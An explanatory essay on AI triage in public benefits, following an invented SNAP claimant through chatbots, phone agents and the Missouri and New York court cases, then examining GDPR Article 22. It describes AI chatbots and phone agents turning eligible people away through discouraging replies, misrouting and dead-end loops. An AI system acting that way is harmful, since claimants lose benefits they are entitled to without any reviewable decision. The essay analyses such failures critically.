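# When AI triage decides who gets help: judging whether an advisory tool turns eligible people away

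## How AI triage fits into a claim for help

Triage, in public services, means sorting people or claims by apparent need, eligibility or risk before anyone formally decides. Receptionists and caseworkers have always done this, but public bodies now hand part of the work to software, some of which runs on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Most of these systems are advisory tools, which means their output formally counts as information or a non-binding recommendation, and an official keeps the power to grant or refuse help. For example, a chatbot may point a visitor towards one benefit and away from another, or a score may put one file above another in a caseworker's queue.

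People act on information, though. Someone who reads that she does not seem to qualify may never apply, and an official with forty files may take them in the order they appear on the screen. A public body that lets this happen is doing de facto gatekeeping, which means controlling who gets a benefit without having, or admitting to, the power to refuse it. Whether a particular tool has that effect is a question of fact, and depends a good deal on at what stage of a claim the tool is used.

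### One claim from start to finish

Carol Dunning, an invented claimant, is 67 and rents an apartment in Missouri. She has almost no savings and lives alone on a Social Security pension and the pay from three mornings a week at a garden centre. After she pays for rent and prescriptions, her food money runs out in the third week of most months. She could get help from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, which the states run under federal rules. Her income before deductions is slightly above the usual limit, but she still qualifies because a household with a member aged 60 or over is exempt from that limit and only has to pass a second test, on income after deductions for costs such as rent and medical care.

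First, Carol has to learn that SNAP exists and that it might be open to someone with a job and a pension. Many people never get this far. Then she asks whether she qualifies, and here she may use a public chatbot or an eligibility screener, a short questionnaire that ends in a result such as "you may qualify". Next she chooses whether to apply through a website, an office or a phone line. On the phone she may reach an AI agent, software that holds a spoken conversation, works out what the caller wants and then passes the call on or ends it. Then she files. SNAP pays from the date of application, so if she delays for a month because she doubts she qualifies, she ordinarily loses a month's food money.

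After filing, Carol supplies evidence of her rent, pay and medical bills and completes the interview SNAP requires. Software may read the documents and flag gaps. Other tools, which she doesn't see, can sort claims for staff by urgency, completeness, or the estimated chance of error or fraud. A caseworker then decides, normally within 30 days of the application. If the decision goes against her, she gets a written notice and has 90 days to ask for a hearing.

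In the study of public administration, the caseworker is called a street-level bureaucrat, a front-line official whose everyday choices determine what a policy means for the public. The learning, paperwork and psychological strain Carol has gone through by this point are called her administrative burden.

### Screeners and chatbots

Carol might put her question to either of two quite different machines.

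A rule-based screener works rather like a tax form, applying eligibility rules that its designers wrote as a chain of conditions. For example, it collects everyone's age, skips the first income test if anyone is 60 or over, adds up the income, subtracts the deductions, and compares the result with the limit. The same inputs give the same result every time, and an auditor who finds a wrong result can trace it to the rule that produced it. Mistakes are repeated too. If the designers left out the age rule, every applicant in the state in Carol's position gets the same false "not eligible", meaning a result of "not eligible" for someone who qualifies. The calculation also leaves out any fact that the questions don't cover.

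A chatbot built on a language model need not contain any such chain. The model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Public bodies commonly pair it with software that searches official pages for passages resembling the question and passes them to the model, which composes a reply from them. Carol can ask in her own words, and ask again if she doesn't understand, but the chatbot may not collect the facts that decide her case. If she gives her monthly income and asks about food stamps, but leaves out her age because she doesn't know it matters, the reply may apply the usual income limit. Its conclusion could then be wrong for her even if every sentence matched an official page. A different wording might also have produced a different answer, so an auditor cannot clear a chatbot by checking one reply.

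Designers can combine the two, using a chatbot to gather the facts and coded rules to work out the result. Anyone judging a tool should find out early which part generates the words "you do not seem to qualify".

### America.gov

The most prominent current example is America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to the federal government. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built it, and the General Services Administration runs it. According to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026), it uses two language models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's AI business. Visitors type or speak a question, without an account, and get a written answer with links to official pages. The answers draw on about 29,000 government websites.

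*The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) lists eligibility criteria among the things people can ask the site about, along with benefits, forms, fees and deadlines. Someone claiming a Social Security pension can learn the age at which payments start, how early to apply, where to apply and what information to have ready. She can also upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means. At launch she could not file anything through the site. When asked to submit a form, it mostly directed users to the agency's own website (Kniep, 2026, *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do*). In Carol's claim, the site can address whether SNAP applies and where to go, but it does not file the application, which is the step that fixes her payment date.

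Oberoi reports that the site advises visitors to double-check important information and declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. Scribner tried one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future. The reply opened with "I cannot give investment, tax, or legal advice" and then described what families typically do. The visitor therefore gets the disclaimer along with the guidance she probably came for. The site also encourages people to be specific, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances". Whatever its legal status, an answer fitted to one woman's dates and state is hard to distinguish from advice on her case. To get such an answer, Carol would also need to know which of her circumstances matter, and she doesn't.

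In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions around the time of its launch and got some right answers and some wrong ones. The questions were on topics such as autism and vaccines, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately it answers questions about benefits.

Some of those answers changed within the day. According to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), the site stopped answering a question about who won the 2020 election while President Trump was still speaking at the launch. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tracked a question about grocery prices. The site answered it with official data in the morning, refused it in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by the evening. None of this concerned benefits,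 but two people asking the same question about SNAP a few hours apart could, in principle, get opposite answers, and a test of such a tool holds only for the day of the test.

A bigger change should come in early 2027, when the site begins to take forms, applications and renewals. In the preview Kniep describes for Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers people over 65, the applicant lets the site fetch her records from Social Security, Medicare and the Department of Veterans Affairs. She then checks them, answers a few yes-or-no questions and submits the application. The executive order behind these changes covers federal services with more than 100,000 users a year, apart from tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). It makes Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in, the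 way users prove their identity, and it gives the White House budget office 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect. Kniep adds that phone, mail and walk-in service are to stay.

This could help or hurt people like Carol. A system with her records would have her date of birth, so the omission that spoiled her question would no longer matter. But once a single site both answers the eligibility question and takes the application, a discouraging answer reaches her where she would have applied. SNAP also runs on state systems, which a federal portal does not replace. At the end of October, Robles (2026) reported in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* on a proposal that makes roughly this point. Several former officials want to go beyond the portal and change the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state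 programmes.

Britain has moved more slowly with a similar tool. Its Government Digital Service began testing GOV.UK Chat, which answers from guidance on the government's main website, in 2023. In November 2024 it opened a trial to up to 15,000 business users, with links from 30 pages of business guidance. The service had reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users in the first trials found the answers useful, but that accuracy fell short of what people expect of GOV.UK. Some users also played down the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. America.gov presumably has the same problem, because an official name makes worried people more willing to ask but less inclined to check the answer.

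### Why build them at all

A serious argument for these tools is that they may reach eligible people who never claim. Take-up is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. For years, the US Department of Agriculture has estimated SNAP take-up at roughly half among people aged 60 and over, far below the figure for all ages. Many of those who miss out do not know that they can claim. Carol, who has a job and a pension, is the sort of person who might assume that food stamps are for somebody else. She may first learn otherwise from a chatbot, which she can ask at eleven at night without queuing or feeling embarrassed in front of anyone.

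GSA (2025), which was already testing chatbots for common questions about federal programmes, promised the public easier access to benefits. In Vought (2026), *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, likewise argues that poor digital services make people lose time "or even access to critical services" and push them towards phone calls, office visits and paper.

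It is also only fair to compare the tool with what Carol has now, which is a leaflet, a long wait on the phone and a neighbour's guess, all of which go wrong too. A chatbot that wrongly puts off some eligible people but brings in many more would raise take-up overall. However, the people it puts off are unlikely to be a random selection. They will tend to be those whose eligibility depends on an exception, as Carol's does, and a rise in total take-up can hide them completely.

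### Four ways to settle a case without refusing it

Triage can decide Carol's case even if the tool itself never refuses her anything. It may discourage her from pursuing her claim, the claim may be sent to the wrong place or lost in a slow or broken process, or officials may follow the tool's sorting.

Discouragement is advice, wording or required effort that leads a person not to claim. For example, Carol reads that her income appears to be over the limit and doesn't apply. If she would otherwise have applied, this is a lost claim, meaning a claim that an eligible person would have made but for the tool's answer or routing. Even an accurate list of required documents might discourage her if it is daunting.

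Misrouting sends a person to the wrong benefit, office or channel, so the right claim is made late or never. For example, Carol might ring a helpline, mention her age and ask about help with food. The phone agent connects her to a lunch club for the elderly, and no SNAP application is started. She may enjoy the lunches, and nobody has been rude to her or told her anything untrue, so the mistake is hard to spot from the outside.

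Or she does apply, but something goes wrong before her eligibility is decided. The upload fails, the sign-in system cannot match her identity, or a sorting tool puts her file last in the queue and the interview call finally comes while she is at work. Her claim may end without a decision, or it may end in a procedural denial, which is a refusal because a step such as an interview was missed rather than because the person was ineligible.

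The remaining way a tool can affect a claim is by influencing staff. If it marks Carol's file as likely to contain an error, the caseworker may ask for more proof than usual or interpret an ambiguous payslip against her. The underlying habit is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. A refusal may well follow, but it goes out in the caseworker's name, and the notice may not mention the tool.

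Appeal rights work tolerably well in this last situation and badly in the others. An appeal requires a refusal to challenge, and usually a notice that starts a deadline. If a caseworker follows the sorting and turns Carol down, she has both, even if she never learns of the score. If a chatbot discourages her or a phone agent misroutes her, she has neither, and she probably won't look for a remedy because she thinks she just asked a question and got an answer. Claims lost in the process fall in between. Carol can appeal a procedural denial, but the hearing may consider only whether she missed the interview, not whether she qualifies. Some systems also let people challenge a delay, but only after they have filed, which excludes anyone who gave up at the sign-in page.

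Carol may also leave no trace. America.gov promises on its privacy page not to save conversations, Bureaucracy Times notes. That is a sensible protection for people who type their incomes and illnesses into a government website, but if an answer about SNAP later turned out to be wrong, nobody could search the conversations for the people who had relied on it. Missouri would receive one application fewer, and its figures would not distinguish Carol from a neighbour who never needed help.

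## How front desks turn people away without refusing them

Public offices were losing applicants like Carol long before chatbots, and researchers and judges have worked out in some detail how it happens. Their accounts are useful to anyone who runs an AI front door, meaning the chatbot, screener or phone agent that a claimant meets first, because much of what can go wrong there has already gone wrong at a reception desk or on a phone line.

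### Why offices ration

The standard account comes from Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, who wrote about teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that their routines and shortcuts add up to the policy the public gets, whatever the legislature wrote. These workers never have enough time or money for everyone they serve, and a bigger budget doesn't solve this, because a better service attracts more people.

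A welfare office with more applicants than it can serve can't raise its prices as a shop would, and it can't lawfully refuse someone who qualifies, so it rations help by making it harder to get. People have to wait or come back another day, or they never fully learn what they could claim. Lipsky did not think it took bad people to do this. A receptionist with thirty people waiting and one caseworker free is being fairly reasonable when she tells the thirty-first to try tomorrow. But he may have given up a morning's pay to come and may not return, and the receptionist sees only a shorter queue.

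In *Bureaucratic Disentitlement in Social Welfare Programs* (1984), Lipsky argued that a government that wants to spend less can shrink a benefit without changing the law. It can leave posts unfilled, demand another document, or stop telling people that a programme exists. These steps need no vote and look like routine administration, so opponents have little to campaign against. The same long queue may therefore result from overload or from a decision to leave the office overloaded. Claimants lose the same money either way, and an auditor can record where they drop out without first establishing anyone's motives.

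In *Administrative Exclusion*, Brodkin and Majmundar (2010) describe welfare offices as having an official job, deciding claims, and an unofficial one as "informal gatekeepers", whose ways of working make claiming easier or harder. They call it administrative exclusion when people go without a benefit because of how the office works, rather than because they are ineligible or don't want it. A lost claim is one example. A falling caseload might mean exclusion, but it might also mean that people found jobs or that the rules changed, so anyone alleging exclusion has to address those explanations.

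Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public policy, have done the most to describe the same encounter from the claimant's side. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, which they wrote with two co-authors (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023), divides administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Finding out whether you are eligible is a learning cost, paperwork is a compliance cost, and stress and stigma are psychological costs, according to a brief from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity (*How Administrative Burdens Can Harm Health*).

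Keeping these burdens separate helps when judging a chatbot, because the chatbot may reduce one and leave the others unchanged. If it tells Carol about the age exemption, she has much less to learn, but she still has to find her medical bills and get through an interview. A high satisfaction score for the chatbot would not reflect those remaining burdens.

Herd and her colleagues also argue that burdens both cause and result from inequality. The same form is harder for someone with no internet, poor eyesight or a job that forbids phone calls. Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality*, add that burdens tend to be higher where private companies deliver a benefit, which is relevant when a vendor supplies the tool. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* reports that SNAP enrolment in Indiana was down 15% one year after the state automated the help its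 caseworkers had given.

### New York's job centres

In March 1998 New York City began converting its 31 welfare offices into "job centres". Congress had rewritten the welfare law two years earlier to push people on cash assistance towards work, and the new centres put work first. The work requirements for cash assistance did not affect eligibility for food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but people applied for all three at the same desks.

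Seven applicants sued Mayor Rudolph Giuliani and other officials that December. Judge William Pauley heard 15 witnesses over three days in January 1999, and his opinion in *Reynolds v. Giuliani* (Pauley, 1999) describes the application process almost desk by desk. A receptionist told the applicant that cash help was time-limited and that she would have to look for work while she applied. She then filled in the form that started her application. A financial planner checked for emergencies and asked whether relatives, savings or another programme could help instead. An employment planner set her job-search tasks, and she had to report somewhere every weekday for 35 to 50 days.

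In the first four weeks of the centre in Jamaica, Queens, 84% of those seeking help left without filing, according to the plaintiffs, and at the Greenwood centre over 69% did. Jamaica's monthly average was lower, at about 49%, and at Tremont, which opened later, the weekly share fell from 34% to about 20% during December 1998. Some of these people may not have qualified, and the opinion gives no count of those who did.

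But a study of the two centres found that 23% of the financial planners at Jamaica and 17% at Greenwood were trying to discourage people from applying. One staff member worried that some planners spent two or three hours talking people into withdrawing. Others said their managers meant "Diversion First" when they said "Work First".

Staff also turned people away without having to persuade them not to apply. At Jamaica, staff told most people who arrived after 11 a.m. to come back the next day. At Greenwood, they logged the people they had turned away under the next business day, which hid the delay in the records. Patricia Smith, a senior city official, said she was surprised and outraged when her own auditors told her about this in December 1998. The practice was evident from the application logs, which showed no arrivals after 12:30.

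A badly designed form also delayed urgent help. People with almost no money were entitled to food stamps within seven days, and the law required the city to identify them when they asked for help. Lue Garlick, who was homeless and pregnant with twins, reported an emergency on one form but did not request a special interview on another, so the centre did not process her claim as urgent. She first tried to apply on 16 November and got her food stamps on 19 December, having gone without food more than once. A badly built chatbot can fail people in much the same way, by making no use of an important fact because of where they entered it.

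Staff also sent hungry people to food pantries, which played the same role as the lunch club in Carol's story. The city maintained that the pantries only tided people over until their urgent food stamps arrived. But the stamps so often failed to arrive on time that Judge Pauley concluded the pantries were replacing them.

A financial planner testified that if an applicant missed an appointment with the employment planner, she would reject the applicant's food stamp and Medicaid claims along with the cash claim. "It's a package deal," she said. When a planner decided early on that an applicant was ineligible, he told her so aloud and sent no letter. Without a letter, she had no stated reason to dispute and might not know that she could ask for a hearing.

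Pauley thought the plaintiffs were likely to win, which is all a preliminary order requires. He told the city to let people apply on their first visit, decide on food stamps and Medicaid separately from cash aid, and put its decisions in writing. He also stopped it from opening more job centres until he had ruled on a plan to retrain staff. NCLEJ's *Another Court Victory in Reynolds* (2000), from the legal centre that represented the plaintiffs, reports that he refused to lift the order in July 2000. The city audited 29 centres that September. The Second Circuit's *Reynolds v. Giuliani* (2007) recounts that Pauley, relying partly on that audit, found that a significant share of eligible applicants had still not received urgent food stamps within seven days.

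The final judgment in *Reynolds v. Giuliani* (Pauley, 2005) required a check worth borrowing. Twice a year, the city had to sample 50 withdrawn cash applications and give the complete files to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Offices usually treat a withdrawal as the applicant's own choice and look no further. The check still missed anyone who left before filing, because they had no file. In October 2007, the Second Circuit reversed the order against the state officials who were supposed to supervise the city, because the record did not support holding the state liable (*Reynolds v. DeBuono*, 2007).

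### Missouri's phone line

Carol would apply in Missouri, where software has done much of what New York's receptionists did. Judge Douglas Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described the system in a 9 May 2024 order in *Holmes v. Knodell*.

Federal rules normally make the state schedule the SNAP interview. Missouri had a waiver that let it send a letter instead, telling the applicant to ring a call centre within five days. If nobody had interviewed her by day 30, the computer automatically denied her application, even if she had been ringing all month.

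When she rang, the phone software checked whether she needed an interview and then counted the callers already waiting. If more than a set number were waiting, it estimated her wait and added padding, which was two hours in May 2023. If the total ran past closing time, the software played a recorded message and ended the call. The lines were nominally open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of 2023 the centre routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m.

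The department also rang applicants with an automatic dialler. Most got one call. Anyone who answered but couldn't spare twenty or thirty minutes could press 2, and the dialler never tried that application again. Carol, answering at the garden centre, would probably press 2.

She could have booked an appointment, but she didn't know how. The phone menu had no option for it, and the system offered appointments only to callers who had got into the queue, who needed them least. The department's website had a chatbot that could book appointments, but when Denise Davis, one of the plaintiffs, tried twice to complete her interview through the chat, it sent her to the call centre each time. The call centre's message for callers it turned away suggested, among other things, trying the chat.

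Before that message appeared in early 2023, callers heard only that the centre could not take their call. Because the new recording listed other options, the department began describing these calls as "redirected" instead of "deflected", though callers still could not reach anyone to interview them.

The best-known figures from the order need some care:

- Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that got into the interview queue. Harpool gives no period for this figure, and it leaves out everyone who never reached the queue.
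- In July 2023 the software turned away 64,053 calls from that queue. These are calls, not people. Mary Holmes, the lead plaintiff, who has throat cancer, rang at least eleven times in about a month.
- During 2023 the department denied "almost 60,0000" new and renewal applications for want of an interview. The misprint presumably stands for 60,000.
- The order says in one place that half of *applications* failed for this reason in one month of 2023, and in another that over half of *denials* did in July 2023.

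The last two claims are very different, because one is about denials and the other is about applications. If a state receives 10,000 applications in a month and denies 6,000, half of them for lack of an interview, those 3,000 are 50% of denials but 30% of applications. The claim about denials is safer to quote because it refers to a named month and appears in Harpool's account of the process. Both claims count procedural denials, which don't show how many of the applicants were eligible. The state did not dispute before Harpool that Holmes and Davis, at least, were eligible.

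He ruled for the plaintiffs and ordered monthly reports. A year later, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), he found no progress. In March 2025 the average wait in the interview queue was almost 50 minutes, and the longest was over six hours. He called it "shocking" that 48.22% of applications had failed solely for lack of an interview. That figure may again be a share of denials, which is what he had told the state to report. His targets were for nine in ten callers to wait no more than 20 minutes and for no more than 20% of applications to fail for a missed interview. He also barred the state from denying people who had made reasonable attempts, such as calling more than once and being cut off by the system.

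Missouri objected that this was micromanagement and that it was doing what it could with the staff it had. Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* (2026) reports that the state argued on appeal that the plaintiffs had their benefits by then and that things were changing fast after the pandemic. Judge Bobby Shepherd (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Holmes v. Bax*, upheld the ruling that the state had violated Holmes's and Davis's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He wrote that a hearing after the denial was not enough when the benefit at stake was food. But on 19 August 2026 the court also threw out the statewide order, because Harpool had not considered whether some other legal remedy would do and because the order covered every applicant in Missouri when only a few had sued. The case has gone back to Harpool.

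Shepherd also held that private citizens cannot sue under the SNAP Act to enforce its promise of "timely, accurate, and fair service" or the right to apply on the first day of contact. Pauley had let New Yorkers sue under the same provisions in 1999. Two kinds of claim survive in Missouri, but neither helps much if someone gave up on the phone before filing. One is the constitutional claim of Holmes and Davis, who had filed and been denied. The other is a disability discrimination claim by Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy and asked the department for help with his paperwork but got none.

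Other applicants have not necessarily done better in court. In late May 2026, a federal judge ruled against a group of Alaskans who wanted the state to process food assistance applications on time (Stone, 2026, *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans' lawsuit over SNAP delays*). In Missouri itself, more people were applying for SNAP by November 2026 but fewer were getting approved. Advocates were asking whether added paperwork was keeping eligible people out (Cunningham, 2026, *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP*). The totals can't answer that because they don't show which of the applicants who weren't approved would have qualified.

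### Who made the choices

Somebody chose the queue limit, the two hours of padding, and what happens when a person presses 2, but no official in Missouri looked at Davis's situation and decided to keep her from an interview. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had predicted roughly this in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which looked at student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands, where computers had taken over routine cases. At first, an official read a file and used her judgement. Later, officials filled in screens, and the software limited what they could enter. Finally, the system handled ordinary cases by itself, and the remaining staff built it, ran it or answered questions about it.

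Bovens and Zouridis argued that in such a system, discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules, moves to the designers. Designers who turn a law into code must decide what counts as income, which facts to ask for and what happens on day 30, and these choices then bind everyone. The worry is that they end up making something like law without the scrutiny that lawmakers get.

Other researchers reply that staff in digital offices still use their judgement. Aurélien Buffat, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), argued that technology is only one influence on front-line discretion, and that it can support officials' judgement as well as restrict it. Events in Missouri give this some support. Staff at one office declined to interview Holmes on the day she came in, although she had paid a relative to drive her there. A worker who finally spoke to Davis hung up on her. But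 when the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the department the names of just over three dozen people who couldn't get interviews, it promptly scheduled them, so officials evidently could get people through.

But staff could make exceptions only for people who reached them, which is no help to a caller the software has already cut off. So the two positions are more compatible than they sound. Designers hold most of the discretion until a claimant reaches a person, and staff hold a good share of it after that, minus whatever they give up by deferring to the machine. When an AI tool handles first contact, claimants reach a person later in the claim, and someone like Carol may never reach one.

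A chatbot built on a language model is also harder to fit to the original argument, because Bovens and Zouridis had in mind rules that somebody had coded. The chatbot's designers choose the source pages, the instructions and perhaps the tone, but nobody writes the sentence that tells Carol her income looks too high. The practical question is then who has the authority to change the instructions and whether that person ever reads the answers.

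### A map of exits

An exit is any point where a person's contact with the service can end without a filed claim, or where a filed claim can end without anyone deciding whether she is eligible. New York had exits at the reception desk, in the planner's office and on a form with a box to tick. To map an AI front door, somebody has to go through it as a claimant would, take every branch, and write down for each exit what the person is told, what record remains, and how she can still file. For Carol, part of the map might look like this:

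| Exit | What she is told | What record remains | How she can still file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot suggests her income is too high | She may not qualify | None, if the service keeps no conversations | Through the application form, if the reply links to it |
| Phone agent sends her to a lunch club | A name and address | A call marked as resolved | By realising the mistake and ringing again |
| Interview line is full | A recorded list of other channels | A call counted as "redirected" | She has filed, but needs an interview before day 30 |
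| Sign-in cannot match her identity | An error message | A failed log-in with no claim attached | On paper, or online without an account |
| Staff persuade her to withdraw | Spoken advice | A withdrawn application, perhaps with no reason given | By applying again, with a later payment date |

Software settings are a better source than the policy manual for learning how people get turned away. Missouri's policy offered everyone an interview, but the padding set in the phone software closed the line at 2 p.m. The time of day also matters in person, and people who reached the Jamaica office after 11 a.m. were turned away.

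The record column should show what happened to the person, whatever the system calls it, because "redirected", "resolved" and "withdrawn" all sound as if the person's problem is over. Where possible, the map should also show how many people leave at each exit, with repeat calls from the same person linked.

The last column is the easiest to fill in too generously. A link to another channel counts only if it leads to a filed claim. The mapper has to follow each link to check, or she will miss loops like the one between Missouri's chat and its call centre. The test is exact for SNAP, where an application counts as filed once it has a name, an address and a signature. At each exit before filing, the mapper can check whether Carol could submit all three at that point.

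## What makes advice or sorting a decision

Mapping where people drop out does not show whether the tool contributed. Someone who closes a chatbot after a discouraging reply may never have meant to apply. To call that reply a decision, we need to know what the person would have done after a different reply.

### The counterfactual test

A tool decides a person's case to the extent that changing its output, with the facts of the case held fixed, changes whether she gets the benefit. For example, suppose Carol's age, rent, pay and prescriptions stay the same, and only the tool's reply changes, from "your income appears to be over the limit" to "you may qualify, and here is the form". If she would get SNAP after the second reply but not after the first, the reply decides her case. It doesn't decide her case if she would apply after either reply, or after neither.

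Carol gets one reply and acts on it, so a tester has to compare groups rather than run the test on her alone. As an invented example, suppose 100 eligible people in her position all got an encouraging reply, and 60 applied and 50 got the benefit. If they had all got a discouraging reply instead, 15 would have applied and 12 would have got it. The reply therefore determines the outcome for at least 38 of the 100, although only caseworkers can grant or refuse the benefit.

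This measures the tool's power over the outcome, not whether the tool is at fault. If a woman thought food stamps were for other people and applies because the tool correctly tells her "you may qualify," the tool has decided her case too, and for the better. For someone who is ineligible, the reply normally doesn't change whether she gets the benefit, because a caseworker would refuse her anyway, though it may save her the time of applying.

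The tester also has to choose what to compare the reply with. Comparing it with the opposite reply shows how much power the tool has. Comparing it with no tool, which for Carol means the leaflet, the phone queue and the neighbour, shows whether the public is better off with it. The tester should count delay as well as outright loss, since a late application also costs Carol money.

The test has a flaw, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the chatbot puts Carol off, but the phone line would have cut her off before her interview anyway. Correcting only the chatbot would still leave her with nothing, and so would repairing only the phone line, because she would never apply. Tested one at a time, neither seems to have decided anything, though together they kept her from getting the benefit. The solution is to test each point where people can drop out on the assumption that the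 others are working properly, and then to test the whole route from question to payment.

### Labels, signatures and agreement rates

A tool can decide who gets help even if its owner calls it informational, because the label doesn't determine what people do with the answer. People who run these tools usually rely on the label or something else that is easier to check than outcomes. A disclaimer telling people to check with the agency protects only the agency if nobody does so. If people do check, changing the tool's answer will change fewer outcomes, and the counterfactual test will show this.

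An agency may instead point out that a person signs every refusal. This is relevant to people who filed, but the signer may have considered the case for an hour or only clicked a button. Signed refusals also provide no evidence about people who never reached a caseworker.

The rate at which caseworkers agree with a tool can mislead in both directions. If they agree on 95% of files, they may be following the tool, or they and the tool may both be reading the same payslip correctly. Low agreement doesn't show that the tool has little influence. Suppose it flags 100 eligible claimants as likely errors, and caseworkers refuse 30 of them but would have refused only 5 without the flags. Caseworkers overrode the tool in 70 cases, yet the flags still led them to refuse 25 more eligible people. Detecting this effect requires a comparison with similar files that carry no flag.

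### A score that counted as a decision

The best-known legal rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

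In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seemed to offer when a machine produces a score and a person makes the decision. The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after the private German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

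The judges required that there be a decision, that it rest solely on automated processing, and that its effects be legal or similarly significant. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but according to its preamble one "may include a measure", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The effects were significant enough because the German court that referred the case had found that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself counted as a decision.

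The judges also worried that if the score were only a preparatory act, OQ would have nobody to ask for an explanation of it. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the judgment, a benefits agency cannot lawfully use a score with this much influence unless an exception applies, and the realistic exception is legislation that authorises it. The CJEU held that such legislation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give her view and challenge the decision, and must require measures to minimise errors.

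The ruling's reach is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about the banks. The same score would not have been a decision if the lender had mostly ignored it. That reading is sensible and close to the counterfactual test, but "refusal in almost all cases" is strictly an agreement rate. A bank that could see OQ's income and debts might have turned down many of the same people. Anyone relying on SCHUFA against a benefits office would need evidence of what caseworkers do with a score, which an office that has never looked will not have. The worry about explanations is also weaker when one agency both runs the tool and decides the claim, because it can explain both.

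In 2020, a Dutch court considered a similar question about SyRI, a government system that combined official records to flag people for possible welfare fraud. Campaigners argued that submitting a risk report on someone was an automated decision. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a report had a significant effect on the person but found no legal effect. It declined to say whether Article 22 applied, and assessed the effect under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

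Six months before the SCHUFA judgment, Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that recommendations should count as decisions where they lead to a particular result. Their example was a tool that finds similar past cases for a public servant who is deciding on a welfare benefit. They thought it absurd that an agency could escape the rule by including a person in the process, even if that person's involvement made no practical difference. They also set out the obvious objection that their reading makes the word "solely" redundant, and courts try to give every word in a statute some meaning.

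I find Davis and Schwemer's argument strong for scores but harder to apply to chatbots. They quote the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who defines a decision about a person as taking a particular attitude or stance towards her, as distinct from steps that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". A reply telling Carol that her income looks too high arguably takes a stance on her, but it also heads off a decision, because no caseworker will open her file.

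### Where the decision sits in a chain of steps

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified five complications for Article 22 when a case passes through several stages, some automated and some not. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who reviewed their article for Jotwell, thought the last was perhaps the most significant. The benefits examples that follow are invented.

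Human review may be adequate on average even if some people get none. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims and its staff read 9,500 of them carefully. The software closes the other 500 as incomplete, and nobody looks at them. The office can truthfully report that people review 95% of its claims, but if Carol's claim is among the 500, no person has reviewed it.

It can also be unclear which step is the decision. A tool gives Carol's file a high error score, which triggers a request for six months of pay records. She can't get them from the garden centre in time, and a caseworker refuses her for missing evidence. The decision could be the score, the request or the refusal. Since SCHUFA, a court can place the decision at an earlier step, but the ruling doesn't settle which step to choose when several mattered.

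Another question is whether a significant effect has to happen or only has to be possible. Suppose a fraud flag leads to a lost benefit for 10 people in 100 and to nothing for the other 90. If only actual harm counts, the agency can't know in advance whom to protect, and Carol may not learn that she had rights until after she needed them. If possible harm is enough, all 100 get the safeguards, including 90 who would never have noticed the flag.

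An automated step early on can also remove options that no later official can restore. If a housing office has 500 applicants and a tool shortlists 50, an official may interview all 50, ignore their scores and choose fairly, but her independence doesn't help the other 450. Similarly, if a phone agent sends Carol to a lunch club instead of to a caseworker, the caseworkers can't help her, however good they are.

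Finally, focusing on the last step can hide what shaped it. Suppose software summarises Carol's file and leaves out her prescription costs. The caseworker reads the summary, applies the law correctly and refuses her. An inspector who asks whether the caseworker exercised real judgement will conclude that she did. Hildebrandt argues that earlier automated steps arrange the choices presented to the person who makes the final one.

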